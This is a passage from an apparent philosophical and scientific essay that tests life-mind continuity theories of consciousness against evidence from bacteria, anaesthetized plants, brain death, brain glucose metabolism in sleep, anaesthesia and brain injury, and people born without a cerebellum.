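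He concludes that the case for biopsychism is inconclusive, and so is the case for restricting sentience to animals. To find out how widespread sentience is, researchers need a tested theory of consciousness, but they can't test one without already assuming something about which organisms are sentient. He points out that Godfrey-Smith ultimately excludes bacteria because feeling doesn't seem to be part of what they do. Thompson, who once watched the biologist Lynn Margulis's films of microbes, has no trouble seeing feeling there, but neither impression is evidence. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the life-mind theorist than for the critic, since only the theorist who takes the first way out needs bacteria to be conscious.

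### The voltage across a bacterial membrane

In *Transformer* (2022), a book about metabolism, the biochemist Nick Lane speculates that feeling may be based in the membrane potential, the difference in voltage between the inside and outside of a cell.

A bacterium that respires takes electrons from its food and uses the energy they release to pump protons, which carry a positive charge, out through its membrane. The membrane is oily and lets few of them leak back, so the inside of the cell becomes negative relative to the outside, typically by between 100 and 200 millivolts. That is about a tenth of the voltage of a torch battery, but the membrane is only some 5 nanometres thick. At 150 millivolts the electric field across it is

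0.15 V ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁹ m) = 3 × 10⁷ V/m

or about ten times the field that makes a spark jump through dry air.

The protons tend to flow back because the negative charge inside attracts them and because the outside is usually more acidic, meaning that protons are more concentrated there. Biochemists add the two effects together. At room temperature, each unit of pH difference adds about 59 millivolts, so a cell with a membrane potential of 120 millivolts and a pH difference of half a unit has a total of about 150 millivolts. Returning protons drive a rotating protein that makes ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's chemistry. In many bacteria they also turn the motors used for swimming and help bring in nutrients.

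The voltage therefore reflects several aspects of the cell's condition at once. It tends to fall when food or oxygen runs short, when the cell uses energy faster than it can replace it, and when a toxin makes the membrane leak. A change in voltage quickly affects swimming, feeding and the supply of ATP. Lane's idea is attractive because it identifies a definite living process, and neurons signal by changing the same kind of voltage.

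A summary of a cell's condition need not be felt, however. A car battery's voltage reflects the car's condition, falling when the alternator fails or the headlights stay on overnight, but the car feels nothing. The strength of the field cannot be what matters either, because the insulating layers in computer chips withstand stronger fields. Lane therefore has to rely on the fact that metabolism sustains the field, and would have to explain why a field sustained in this way is felt. Thompson makes the same objection to Reber and Baluška's proposal about excitable membranes, because knowing which structure lets a cell sense its surroundings does not tell us how that structure gives rise to experience.

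Neurons also maintain the potential in dreamless sleep, so it cannot by itself account for the difference between having experiences and having none. In 2014, Norman Cook, Gil Carvalho and Antonio Damasio traced sentience to the sudden reversal of voltage in excitable cells, but Thompson replies that paramecia, amoebae and plants have excitable cells too. He says neurons seem special because large networks of them generate large-scale electrical fields, which change in characteristic ways between waking and sleep. His explanation adds a condition about how cells work together.

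Other scientists credit bacteria with awareness for reasons that have little to do with life. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021), in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, see no clear point in nature below which organisms lack all awareness. But their theory starts from the exchange of information between any two physical systems, and they extend it to molecules, ecosystems and synthetic constructs. If they are right, bacteria may well be conscious, but not because they are alive.

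### Anaesthetized plants

Plants seem at first to offer better evidence, because some respond to drugs that make people unconscious. Charles Darwin found that chloroform and ether affected the leaf movements of two carnivorous plants, the sundew and the Venus flytrap. The physiologist Claude Bernard immobilized the leaves of *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, with ether vapour. According to *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of this research, such plants regain their movements within minutes once the anaesthetic is gone.

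Baluška and his co-workers returned to these experiments with modern equipment. Yokawa, Kagenishi and colleagues (2018), in *Anaesthetics stop diverse plant organ movements*, used diethyl ether and other anaesthetics, including some with no structural similarity to one another. They filmed plants before and during exposure and after recovery, and recorded electrical signals from the surface of flytraps.

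| Plant | Usual movement | Under anaesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| *Mimosa pudica* | Leaves fold at a touch | No folding |
| Venus flytrap | Trap snaps shut when an insect bends its trigger hairs | Trap stays open, with no action potentials under ether |
| Sundew | Sticky leaves curl around a trapped insect | No curling |
| Pea | Tendrils slowly circle in search of support | Tendrils stop in a curled position |

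An action potential is a brief reversal of the voltage across a membrane that travels from cell to cell, or along a single nerve fibre in an animal. When an insect bends one of a flytrap's trigger hairs, ion channels open and set off an action potential. At room temperature, it takes two touches to close the trap (*Gravity Affects the Closure of the Traps in Dionaea muscipula*). In *Mimosa*, action potentials raise calcium levels in the joint at the base of the leaflets, water moves from one side of the joint to the other, and the leaflets fold. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that ether prevents the calcium and electrical signals that normally follow a touch in the flytrap (*Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*). Yokawa and colleagues found that anaesthetics also disturbed the recycling of membrane inside the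 root cells of thale cress. They concluded that plants could serve as a test system for human anaesthesia.

Some defenders of plant consciousness suggest that because anaesthetics remove awareness in people, they may remove it in plants as well. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020) reply in *Anesthetics and plants* that one drug can have several effects. Anaesthetics alter ion channels and membranes in organisms of every kind. In an animal with a complex brain, this disrupts coordinated activity across networks of neurons, and the animal loses consciousness. In a flytrap, it blocks the action potentials that close the trap. Without them, the trap would stay open whether or not the plant had ever felt anything, so its staying open is not evidence for or against plant consciousness.

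Drugs can also stop movement in people without removing experience. A muscle relaxant given alone leaves a patient unable to move but fully awake. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, numbs a dental patient's jaw, but the patient can still think and listen. It blocks sodium channels in nerves, and plants have no sodium channels of this type. Yet *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* reports that *Mimosa* leaves stop folding when the plant takes up lidocaine through its roots. The Venus flytrap does not respond to the drug. If lidocaine stops the leaf by acting on some other target, and does not make people unconscious, then the leaf's stopping cannot be a sign of lost awareness.

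The argument would also apply to bacteria and to chloroplasts, the structures inside plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. Scientific American's *Plants, Like People, Succumb to Anesthesia* reports that anaesthetics affect both, but few people would conclude that chloroplasts have experiences.

*Anaesthetics and plants*, a reply to Draguhn, accepts that anaesthetics seem to act on many proteins but denies that this makes plants irrelevant to research on anaesthesia. It argues that anaesthetics immobilize plants and animals in the same way, by blocking action potentials, and hypothesizes that plants also lose awareness. The shared mechanism is a good reason to study immobility in plants, but not to accept the hypothesis about awareness, because immobility is not the part of anaesthesia that concerns experience.

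### Do plants need a brain?

The dispute over plants extends beyond anaesthetics. In the 2019 article *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*, the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and his colleagues, including David Robinson and Andreas Draguhn, argued that consciousness requires a brain above a certain level of complexity. Among living things, they argued, only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses have reached that level. In their later article, Draguhn and colleagues add that plants have no nerve cells for detecting injury, and that their electrical signals appear to run one way, with no feedback. A plant therefore has nothing like the network of brain regions that processes pain in mammals.

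In *Plant sentience?*, the philosophers Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer critics of an earlier article in which they raised the possibility that plants are sentient. They warn against double standards and against treating plants as if they were animals. It would be a double standard, for example, to accept flexible behaviour as evidence of feeling in a crab, whose brain is very unlike ours, but dismiss it in a plant merely because a plant has no brain. The absence of neurons counts against plant sentience only if feeling requires neurons or something that works like them. Taiz and his colleagues have to show that it does, just as Seth has to show that feeling requires living matter.

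One fair response is to apply the same behavioural tests to plants and invertebrates. Draguhn and colleagues accept that some invertebrates probably feel pain because they learn new ways to avoid harm and stay away from places where they have been hurt. Nobody has demonstrated either kind of learning in plants. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and her colleagues reported that plants could learn to associate one stimulus with another, but Thompson notes that a later study failed to reproduce the result. The behavioural evidence for feeling is therefore weaker at present in plants than in crabs, though a failure to find learning does not prove that plants feel nothing.

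### Adding a further condition

Most life-mind theorists would rather not defend the claim that bacteria are conscious. Seth suggests that consciousness also requires integrating many kinds of signals in order to survive. As it stands, this requirement does not exclude much. A shoot's growth depends on light, gravity, touch, temperature and water supply, and a bacterium's membrane potential reflects several factors at once. Seth would have to say how many signals are enough, or what sort of integration counts.

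Even if requiring an animal to integrate signals in order to survive does exclude bacteria, a machine could in principle integrate signals too, so the role of life depends on the words "in order to survive". They may describe only how integration evolved, which a functionalist can accept. Or they may mean that integration produces experience only in a system that will perish if it goes wrong. On this second reading life does contribute something, because a bacterium is at risk but doesn't integrate signals, an ordinary computer might integrate signals without being at risk, and only an animal meets both conditions.

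Critics are therefore too quick to conclude that the further condition explains consciousness on its own. But every organism is at risk, so comparing organisms cannot show that the risk makes a difference. Showing that would require something that meets the further condition without being at risk, and nobody has observed such a thing.

Jablonka and Ginsburg propose a more precise condition. They list capacities that they think most scientists would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness, including selective attention, combining features into one perception, assigning value to things, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They look for one ability that requires all of these, and choose unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features from different senses, connect events separated in time, build one association on another,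 and revise what it has learned when the consequences change. A bee might learn that a blue flower with a certain scent has nectar, then learn to expect that flower after another signal, and later stop visiting when the nectar runs out.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka find unlimited associative learning in most vertebrates, in some arthropods such as bees and fruit flies, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They do not find it in sea slugs of the genus *Aplysia* or in roundworms, which can learn only in simpler ways. They modelled their method on the chemist Tibor Gánti's work on the origin of life. Unlimited heredity, the capacity to pass on open-ended variations, requires the other basic capacities of a living system, so its presence is a sign of life. Unlimited associative learning is supposed to be the same sort of sign for consciousness.

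Thompson reviews several of the proposal's weak points. Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers object that the listed capacities may accompany consciousness without making anything conscious. There is also no direct evidence that the learning requires consciousness. Heather Browning and Walter Veit add that a test on people would not settle the matter, because a person who learned in this way unconsciously would still have the kind of brain that supports consciousness. The theory also treats the ability as sufficient evidence of consciousness but not as a requirement for it, so lacking it does not rule out consciousness in bacteria. To exclude them, Jablonka and Ginsburg rely on their further claim that sentience depends on complex cognition.

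They do give life a role. They describe living things as having "vivaciousness", a restless and flexible inner activity that machines lack, and say that the material make-up of organisms allows open-ended change. They treat the control of metabolism as necessary but not sufficient for a mental self. Because all organisms control their metabolism, the bee differs from the roundworm in the organization that supports its learning.

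Jablonka and Ginsburg's method cannot show whether life would still contribute anything once that organization was in place. They remark that learning machines are fairly easy to build and that sentient machines do not exist. A machine that learned as flexibly as a bee would cast doubt on that remark, but it would not refute their view. They chose this ability as a sign of consciousness in animals, where it comes with a particular kind of nervous system in a living body. It may not be a sign of consciousness in a machine that acquired it by other means.

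A life-mind theorist can also deny that the further condition is separate from life. An animal made of billions of cells has to coordinate them to remain one organism, and a nervous system is one way to do this. On the thesis of life-mind continuity, learning and integrating signals are therefore more developed forms of the self-maintenance that a bacterium already carries out. This history of nervous systems is plausible, but it does not show that a mind still needs the metabolism from which it developed. A later form of something can work without the earlier one, as electronic calculators work without the beads of an abacus.

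## People who are alive but not conscious

People lose and regain consciousness while staying alive, and unlike oaks, they can report their experiences, at least afterwards. A woman in deep sleep has the same genes, organs and evolutionary history as she did when she was awake an hour earlier. Comparing her two states therefore leaves far fewer differences to sort through than comparing a dog with a bacterium.

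Most vivid dreams occur in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, whereas people woken from slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, often report nothing. A loud noise will wake a sleeper but not a patient under general anaesthesia or in a coma. Some patients who survive a coma pass into unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state. They open their eyes, sleep and wake, and usually breathe unaided, but they show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show signs of awareness that come and go, such as following a moving object with their eyes or obeying a simple request.

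People in all of these conditions are alive, so being alive cannot explain the differences between them. Neither can most of the body's general upkeep, which also continues in all of them. A life-mind theorist has to find a more specific living process that changes when consciousness does.

### Bodies that outlast the brain

Doctors diagnose death by brain criteria, or brain death, when the whole brain has permanently stopped working, including the brainstem, which drives breathing. A ventilator can move air in and out of the lungs, and the heart generates its own rhythm, so the rest of the body may keep working for a time.

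Many doctors once assumed that the body would survive only briefly after brain death, because they thought the brain integrated all the other organs. In 1998 the neurologist D. Alan Shewmon published a survey of cases that did not fit this assumption. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* reports that, in his survey, 161 bodies survived for a week after the diagnosis, 67 for two weeks, 32 for four weeks, 15 for two months and 7 for more than six months. The longest known case was a boy who developed meningitis at age four. His family kept him at home for most of the next 20 years with a ventilator and tube feeding. When his heart stopped, the autopsy found no recognizable nerve tissue inside his skull.

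Such bodies carry out many of the processes that life-mind theorists cite. The liver, kidneys, circulation and hormone-producing glands keep many chemicals in balance. Cells break down and recycle their waste, wounds heal, and the immune system fights infections. The body also keeps itself warm, though *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* notes that its temperature is lower than normal and it needs blankets. Some brain-dead women have sustained a pregnancy. *Healthy Baby Delivery After 100 Days of Somatic Support* describes a 26-year-old who collapsed when she was 18 weeks pregnant, and whose child was born healthy after doctors supported her body for 100 days. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a review of 35 such pregnancies found 27 live births.

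These pregnancies depend heavily on intensive care. Without a working brain, a body tends to lose water uncontrollably, run short of pituitary hormones and have unstable circulation. Long survival is also rare. Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues (2024), in *Taking the pulse of brain death*, combined 47 articles covering 1,610 patients and found that the body survived for an average of eight days, ranging from 1.6 hours to 19.5 years. No patient whose body survived for a week or more recovered.

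Whether these bodies are living organisms is disputed. Shewmon holds that most of the functions that integrate a body do not depend on the brain. In respiration, for example, the brain drives the movement of air, but the exchange of oxygen and carbon dioxide goes on throughout the body without it. *Death, unity, and the brain* discusses one criticism of his list, that a process is weak evidence for a living organism if it also occurs in cells kept in a dish. Most members of the US President's Council on Bioethics judged it biologically and philosophically defensible to declare a patient dead when the whole brain has failed.

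Brain death is a difficulty for the life-mind theorist whether or not the body is alive. If it is alive, an organism can metabolize, rebuild itself and regulate much of its internal state for years without any experience. If it is dead because the brain no longer integrates it, its cells still metabolize and produce themselves, so those processes are not enough for consciousness either.

The simplest reply is that Seth's argument concerns a living brain that regulates a body, and a brain-dead patient does not have one. This reply is fair, so Shewmon's cases cannot decide between Seth and a functionalist, who would also expect no experience once the brain's organization is gone. They do count against any view on which the life of the body as a whole, or of its individual cells, is enough for consciousness. To defend the claim that the brain's own life explains consciousness, a life-mind theorist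 needs some living process in the brain that varies with consciousness, and the obvious candidate is the brain's use of energy.

### Glucose in sleep and under anaesthesia

The brain runs mainly on glucose. To measure how fast the brain uses it, researchers inject a slightly altered, radioactive form of glucose that cells take up but cannot fully break down. This builds up most where cells are using the most glucose, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner maps the radiation.

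Maquet, Dive and colleagues (1990), in *Cerebral Glucose Utilization During Sleep-Wake Cycle in Man*, used this method on 11 young volunteers, scanning each at least three times, a week apart. Glucose use was about 44% lower in slow-wave sleep than in wakefulness. In REM sleep it was about 4% higher, which was not a significant difference. Only four scans in each kind of sleep met the conditions for a valid measurement, so these figures are uncertain. Buchsbaum, Gillin and colleagues, in *Regional cerebral glucose metabolic rate in human sleep*, studied 36 volunteers and found a smaller reduction in non-REM sleep, about 23%, perhaps because their sleepers were mostly in lighter stages. Like Maquet's group, they found no such reduction in REM sleep, and in their study the cortex tended to use more glucose then than in waking volunteers.

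Propofol, a common anaesthetic, has a similar effect to deep sleep. In *Cerebral Metabolism during Propofol Anesthesia in Humans Studied with Positron Emission Tomography*, six volunteers had one scan while awake and another while receiving enough propofol to make them unresponsive. The brain's average glucose use fell by about 55%, from 29 to 13 micromoles per 100 grams of tissue per minute. It fell more in the cortex (58%) than in the regions beneath it (48%).

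Ketamine, by contrast, did not change the brain's overall use of glucose or oxygen when Långsjö, Maksimow and colleagues (2005, *S-ketamine anesthesia increases cerebral blood flow in excess of the metabolic needs*) gave eight men an anaesthetic dose of S-ketamine, one of the drug's two mirror-image forms. Blood flow to the brain rose by 36%.

An unresponsive patient may still be having experiences. This matters for anyone who links energy with consciousness, because ketamine can leave a patient as unresponsive as propofol does, which seems at first to be a problem for their view. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) made 18 volunteers completely unresponsive, six with each drug, and questioned them when they woke. Nobody in the propofol or xenon groups described any experience, although one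 person given xenon had an impression of having felt something just before waking. All six people given ketamine described long, vivid dreams unrelated to the laboratory.

The brain's glucose use stays near its waking level in REM sleep and under ketamine, when people are unresponsive but dreaming. It falls in deep sleep and under propofol, when people usually report no experience. The comparison draws on separate experiments with different volunteers, but it suggests that the brain's energy use is more closely related to experience than to behaviour. This is the best evidence life-mind theorists have in this area.

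A larger trial found a weaker relation. *Comparative effects of dexmedetomidine, propofol, sevoflurane, and S-ketamine* (2018) randomly assigned 160 healthy men to one of four drugs or a placebo. The researchers chose doses at which about half the men should stop responding to a spoken command.

| Drug | Men | Unresponsive | Brain glucose use, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexmedetomidine | 40 | 55% | 63% |
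| Propofol | 40 | 45% | 71% |
| Sevoflurane | 40 | 85% | 71% |
| S-ketamine | 20 | 45% | 96% |
| Placebo | 20 | 0% | 100% |

Propofol and sevoflurane reduced the brain's glucose use equally, but almost twice as many men became unresponsive on sevoflurane. Dexmedetomidine reduced it the most, yet nearly half the men who received it could still respond. How much glucose the brain uses does not by itself determine whether a person will respond, even if people usually become unresponsive when it falls far enough.

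### A threshold after brain injury

Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, looked for a level of energy use that separates aware patients from unaware ones. They scanned 28 healthy people and 131 patients, of whom 49 were diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, 65 were minimally conscious, and 17 had emerged from the minimally conscious state. Specialists made the diagnoses by repeating a standard behavioural examination, the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, on five consecutive days and using each patient's best result.

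PET studies often compare one part of the brain with another, which does not work if the whole brain is damaged. Stender and colleagues instead compared the cortex with the skin, bone and muscle of the same person's head, tissues that a brain injury does not affect. They used only the better-preserved half of the cortex, because people can be conscious with just one hemisphere.

On this index, unresponsive patients had an average of 38% of normal glucose use, minimally conscious patients 56%, and patients who had emerged 63%. The researchers set the boundary using 35 patients, then tested it on 79 others, where it gave the right diagnosis 87% of the time. The best boundary for the two sets of patients combined was about 42% of normal.

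| Behavioural diagnosis | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive wakefulness | 38 | 11 |
| Minimally conscious | 3 | 62 |

The threshold therefore agreed with the diagnosis in 100 of these 114 patients, or 88%. It identified 95% of the minimally conscious patients and 78% of the unresponsive ones. All 17 patients who had emerged and all the healthy people were above it.

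Of the 11 unresponsive patients above the threshold, eight had regained consciousness a year later and the other three had died. Of the 38 below it, only two were known to have regained consciousness. Stender and colleagues say that energy use accounted for the condition of 94% of the patients, counting imminent recovery as well as current awareness. *Global glucose metabolism rate as diagnostic marker for disorder of consciousness*, a later PET study, gives nearly the same threshold, 41%.

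Stender and colleagues conclude that disorders of consciousness are fundamentally disorders of the brain's energy supply and use. *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* takes the same view, which it calls the neuroenergetics hypothesis. A life-mind theorist can use this work to answer the objection that life stays constant while consciousness comes and goes. The brain's metabolism does not stay constant, and metabolism is the living process that many life-mind theorists already had in mind.

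Yet Stender and colleagues describe the threshold as necessary for regaining awareness, not sufficient, and other measurements support their caution. According to *Mindsight*, a review of diagnostic methods, glucose use in acute coma is about 50–70% of normal, which is above the threshold even though the patient is unconscious. Maquet found that a healthy person in slow-wave sleep uses about 56% of the waking amount, and Stender found the same average percentage in minimally conscious patients. The two groups used different methods, so the match may not be exact. But if the sleeper has no experience and the patient has some, total energy use is unlikely to explain the difference.

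### What the energy pays for

Neurons need energy for housekeeping and for signalling. Housekeeping includes replacing proteins and membranes and keeping a resting cell intact. Signalling takes energy because sodium ions flow into a neuron whenever it fires or receives a signal, and the cell then has to pump them out, using one molecule of ATP for every three ions. The cell also uses energy to recycle the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, the junctions between neurons.

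Energy budgets for the cortex, based largely on rodent data, commonly assign about three-quarters of the total to signalling. If this holds for people, and if housekeeping (the processes that keep the cells alive) uses the same amount of energy in every state, then of every 100 units used when awake, 25 go to housekeeping and 75 to signalling. In slow-wave sleep the total falls to 56 units, leaving 31 for signalling, or about 41% of the waking amount. At Stender's threshold the total is 42 units, leaving 17, or about 23%. On these assumptions, a large loss of signalling would account for the whole reduction in energy use, with no change in housekeeping.

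The assumptions are simplified, especially for injured brains. A damaged cortex may have lost neurons as well as activity, and then it would also need less energy for housekeeping. Stender and colleagues assume that their index reflects the work neurons do, and say that this needs further study. But Maquet and colleagues explain their own results in the same way, suggesting that the brain needs less glucose in slow-wave sleep because fewer signals cross synapses, and more again in REM sleep because signalling resumes.

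If most of the variation in energy use comes from signalling, a functionalist would expect energy use to correlate with consciousness. The brain's parts act on one another through signals between neurons, so a change in the brain's functional organization will usually change how much fuel it uses. A computer's processor likewise draws more power when it is working hard, so an engineer could use an electricity meter to tell a busy machine from an idle one. But the power consumption would not explain what the machine was calculating, and a processor of another design might do the same calculation with a tenth of the power.

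Reduced energy metabolism can be either an effect or a cause of reduced signalling between neurons. Propofol strengthens the signals by which some neurons inhibit others. This reduces activity, which in turn lowers glucose use, although some researchers suspect that anaesthetics also act directly on mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. Brain injury may instead interrupt the supply of fuel or damage the mitochondria first, and signalling then fails because the cells lack energy. In that case, energy would be an enabling condition, as electricity is for a computer.

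Sarasso and colleagues offer evidence that the pattern of signalling matters more than its extent. They applied a magnetic pulse to the cortex, recorded the electrical response across the scalp, and calculated how far the recording could be compressed, as a computer compresses a file. A simple or repetitive response compresses well and gets a low score, while a high score requires many areas to respond in different ways.

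| Drug | Average score awake | Average score under the drug | Experience reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | None |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | None |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | Vivid dreams |

Under propofol, the response stayed near the site of the pulse and soon faded. Under xenon, it spread across much of the cortex, but as a single uniform wave. Despite this difference, scores were low under both drugs and no one reported any experience. Under ketamine, the response was almost as varied as in a waking brain. Stender's patients showed a related difference in glucose use, which was nearly uniform across the cortex of unresponsive patients but varied from region to region in patients with signs of awareness, as it does in healthy people. Minimally conscious patients who could follow commands tended to have higher glucose use in the regions that process sound and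 language.

A life-mind theorist can object to dividing a neuron's energy into signalling and housekeeping. Seth points out that some spikes may protect the cell that fires them, and so do both jobs. Even pumping ions is a metabolic process. These are good reasons to doubt that the division is exact. But to show that metabolism contributes something beyond the signals it powers, the theorist would need two brain states with the same pattern of signalling, different housekeeping and different experience. None of these studies provides such a pair. In sleep, anaesthesia and injury, signalling and energy use changed together, so the results fit both the view that metabolism itself matters and the view that only the organization does.

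### Unresponsive but perhaps aware

All of this evidence depends on judging correctly who is conscious. The usual tests are whether people respond and what they remember, and either can mislead. Noreika (2011) studied volunteers who lost responsiveness under dexmedetomidine, propofol, sevoflurane or xenon. In almost 60% of the sessions, they recalled some experience after they could respond again, whereas Sarasso and colleagues found no such reports after propofol and xenon. The depth of sedation may be part of the reason, since volunteers given dexmedetomidine were more likely to recall something if their sedation was lighter. Errors of memory may also contribute. Sarasso and colleagues warn that people can forget dreams or invent them on waking, though they think it unlikely that everyone in the propofol and xenon groups forgot.

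Some brain-injured patients may be aware but unable to show it. According to *Whole‐brain glucose metabolic pattern differentiates minimally conscious state from unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, brain imaging shows evidence of remaining consciousness in around 40% of patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness. The proportion depends on the method and on what counts as evidence. *PET in conjunction with resting-state functional MRI* covers 84 long-term patients, 47 of them unresponsive, and reports eight cases of hidden processing in the cortex. Even if all eight were unresponsive patients, they would make up only 17% of that group.

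Hidden awareness could make Stender's threshold look less accurate than it is. Some of the 11 unresponsive patients above the threshold may already have been conscious when the researchers scanned them, in which case the scan classified them correctly and the examination did not. Or they may have been unconscious, with brains that were ready to recover. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it used the examination as its standard for current awareness.

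Even a diagnosis of brain death is occasionally wrong. Gambardella and colleagues found nine errors among their 1,610 patients. Eight of the nine had some finding inconsistent with the diagnosis, but their prognosis was no better. The ninth, a newborn, recovered fully. The American girl Jahi McMath survived for more than four years after doctors issued her death certificate. *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* reports that Shewmon, who examined her, believed she no longer met the criteria for brain death and had become minimally conscious.

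These errors do not save the claim that life is enough for consciousness, because to refute it a critic needs only some living people who are unconscious at some time. The boy whose skull contained no nerve tissue was not secretly aware, unless consciousness does not require a brain. A life-mind theorist can more plausibly dispute the critic's examples when the person still has a living brain.

Dreamless sleep is the least settled of these cases. People sometimes report thoughts or images when woken from non-REM sleep, so non-REM sleep is not always unconscious. Some philosophers, Thompson among them, take seriously the idea from Indian philosophy that a minimal awareness persists even without dreams or thoughts. One traditional argument for this is that a person can wake and say that she slept soundly, as though she remembered it. But she may only be inferring it from feeling rested and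 from the time on the clock.

A minimal awareness of this sort would fit Seth's suggestion that all experience rests on a formless feeling of being alive. If it persisted in deep sleep, the sleeper would no longer be an example of life without consciousness. A life-mind theorist could say the same about anaesthesia, since people cannot report an experience they do not remember. But then neither reports nor behaviour could ever count for or against the suggestion. The feeling of being alive also could not explain the difference between this minimal awareness and a vivid dream, because on this view both include that feeling.

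## The cerebellum and the pig brains restored after death

Sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury change both how neurons signal and how much energy they use, so it is hard to tell which change matters for consciousness. Another approach is to compare different pieces of living brain tissue. If some tissue is fully alive but makes little difference to whether a person is conscious, then something other than being alive must distinguish the tissue that does. The usual example is the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure beneath the back of the cerebral hemispheres. In 2019, researchers at Yale University produced another example by reviving cells in the brains of slaughtered pigs.

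### Most of the brain's neurons

The cerebellum makes up about a tenth of the brain's weight but contains most of its neurons. According to a widely cited 2009 count, the human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion (80%) of them in the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex has 16 billion, or 19%, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

These figures are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the 2009 count used the brains of only four men. A later count in five women gave an average of 67 billion. Goriely thinks the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Three counts of the cortex alone gave averages between 10 and 21 billion. Even if the cortex had 21 billion neurons and the whole brain only 61 billion, about two-thirds of the brain's neurons would be outside the cortex, and nearly all of those are in the cerebellum.

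A few people are born without a cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. In 2015 Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman with the condition who had only mild to moderate problems with movement and speech. They also found eight published cases of living patients (Leck and Pickett, 2021, *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis*).

Leck and Pickett add two patients of their own. One, an accountant, saw a doctor about back pain at 55. She had always had poor balance and had broken bones in falls. Doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy when she was two, and nobody had ever scanned her brain. The other, a retired mechanic, came to hospital with headaches at 70. He had spoken indistinctly and struggled with coordination since childhood, and his mother took him out of school after fifth grade. Both had normal strength and sensation.

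In an earlier case, a Londoner called H.C. died in 1939 aged 76, and only dissection revealed that he had almost no cerebellum. Anatomists at Cambridge, who kept his brain for teaching, came to believe that he had moved normally. The neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth in 1994, because every well-described patient with the condition had clear problems with movement. Boyd's *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* later reported from H.C.'s records that he had worked as a manual labourer and that his speech was slow and slurred by his late sixties. A neurologist who examined him at about that time noted a fair memory for events in his own life, limited general knowledge and no "emotional defect". Delusions and memory loss followed a year later.

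*Life without a cerebellum* (Lemon and Edgley, 2010) discusses H.C. alongside H.K., a 59-year-old woman whose doctors discovered her condition when she suddenly lost her hearing. She had never learned to read or write and had mild to moderate difficulties with planning, memory and attention. She worked in an electronics workshop.

None of these doctors set out to measure experience, but the patients show the ordinary evidence of it. They complain of pain, notice that their hearing has gone, and remember and talk about their past. Other patients do less well. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (Gelal et al., 2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment and a 26-year-old woman with mild impairment. Many people with the condition die young, and *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* reports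 that the data on survivors are few and inconsistent, so the adults in the literature may be unusually healthy. But even severe cognitive impairment does not mean that a patient lacks experience.

### What the cerebellum may add

Many neurologists now think that the cerebellum, long regarded as an organ for coordinating movement, also contributes to thought and emotion. Adults whose cerebellum is damaged can develop cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome, which includes blunted emotion and trouble with planning, spatial tasks and language. Leck and Pickett note that people born with a malformed cerebellum show a similar pattern. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* describes a 48-year-old man whose movement, thinking and emotional life developed very slowly in childhood and adolescence but improved over the years. His brain scans showed impairment in an executive control network that,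 in most people, has strong connections with the cerebellum.

Lemon and Edgley are more cautious. They point out that the cognitive deficits tend to be mild, and that a patient who has to keep correcting her posture has less attention to spare for a test.

If the cerebellum affects emotion, a life-mind theorist can say that its cells matter to experience after all. But a person with blunted emotions still feels something. Losing both eyes changes experience far more, and few people conclude that visual experience takes place in the eyes. The cerebellum may likewise affect experience through the signals it sends to the cortex.

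A better objection to the argument from agenesis is that a brain developing without a cerebellum may reorganize itself so that other regions do some of the cerebellum's work. Lemon and Edgley think something like this happens, since sudden damage in adulthood causes much worse impairments than agenesis does. Cases of agenesis therefore don't show that an ordinary cerebellum contributes nothing to consciousness. Adults with cerebellar injuries are better evidence because their brains developed with a cerebellum. They lose coordination, and perhaps some sharpness of thought or feeling, but they stay conscious unless the injury also affects the brainstem.

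Neither group of patients can show that the cerebellum has no experience of its own. Someone who thinks that every cell is sentient, as Reber and Baluška do, could say that a cerebellum feels something the patient never reports. But such a feeling would not be part of the patient's experience, which is what most life-mind theorists want to explain.

### Wiring

Neuroscientists usually explain the difference between the cerebellum and the cortex by their wiring. Signals pass through the cerebellum mostly in one direction. Incoming fibres excite granule cells, which make up nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons. Granule cells excite Purkinje cells, which inhibit the cells that carry the cerebellum's output to the rest of the brain. Neighbouring strips of cerebellar tissue work largely independently. In the cerebral cortex, distant areas excite each other, so activity can circulate among them.

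Several theories of consciousness require this kind of communication. Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, uses the cerebellum as an example of a structure with a huge number of neurons but too little integration to support consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when many specialized parts of the brain can use it at once. It also implies that the cerebellum doesn't support consciousness, because the cerebellum has no long-range connections for sharing information within itself.

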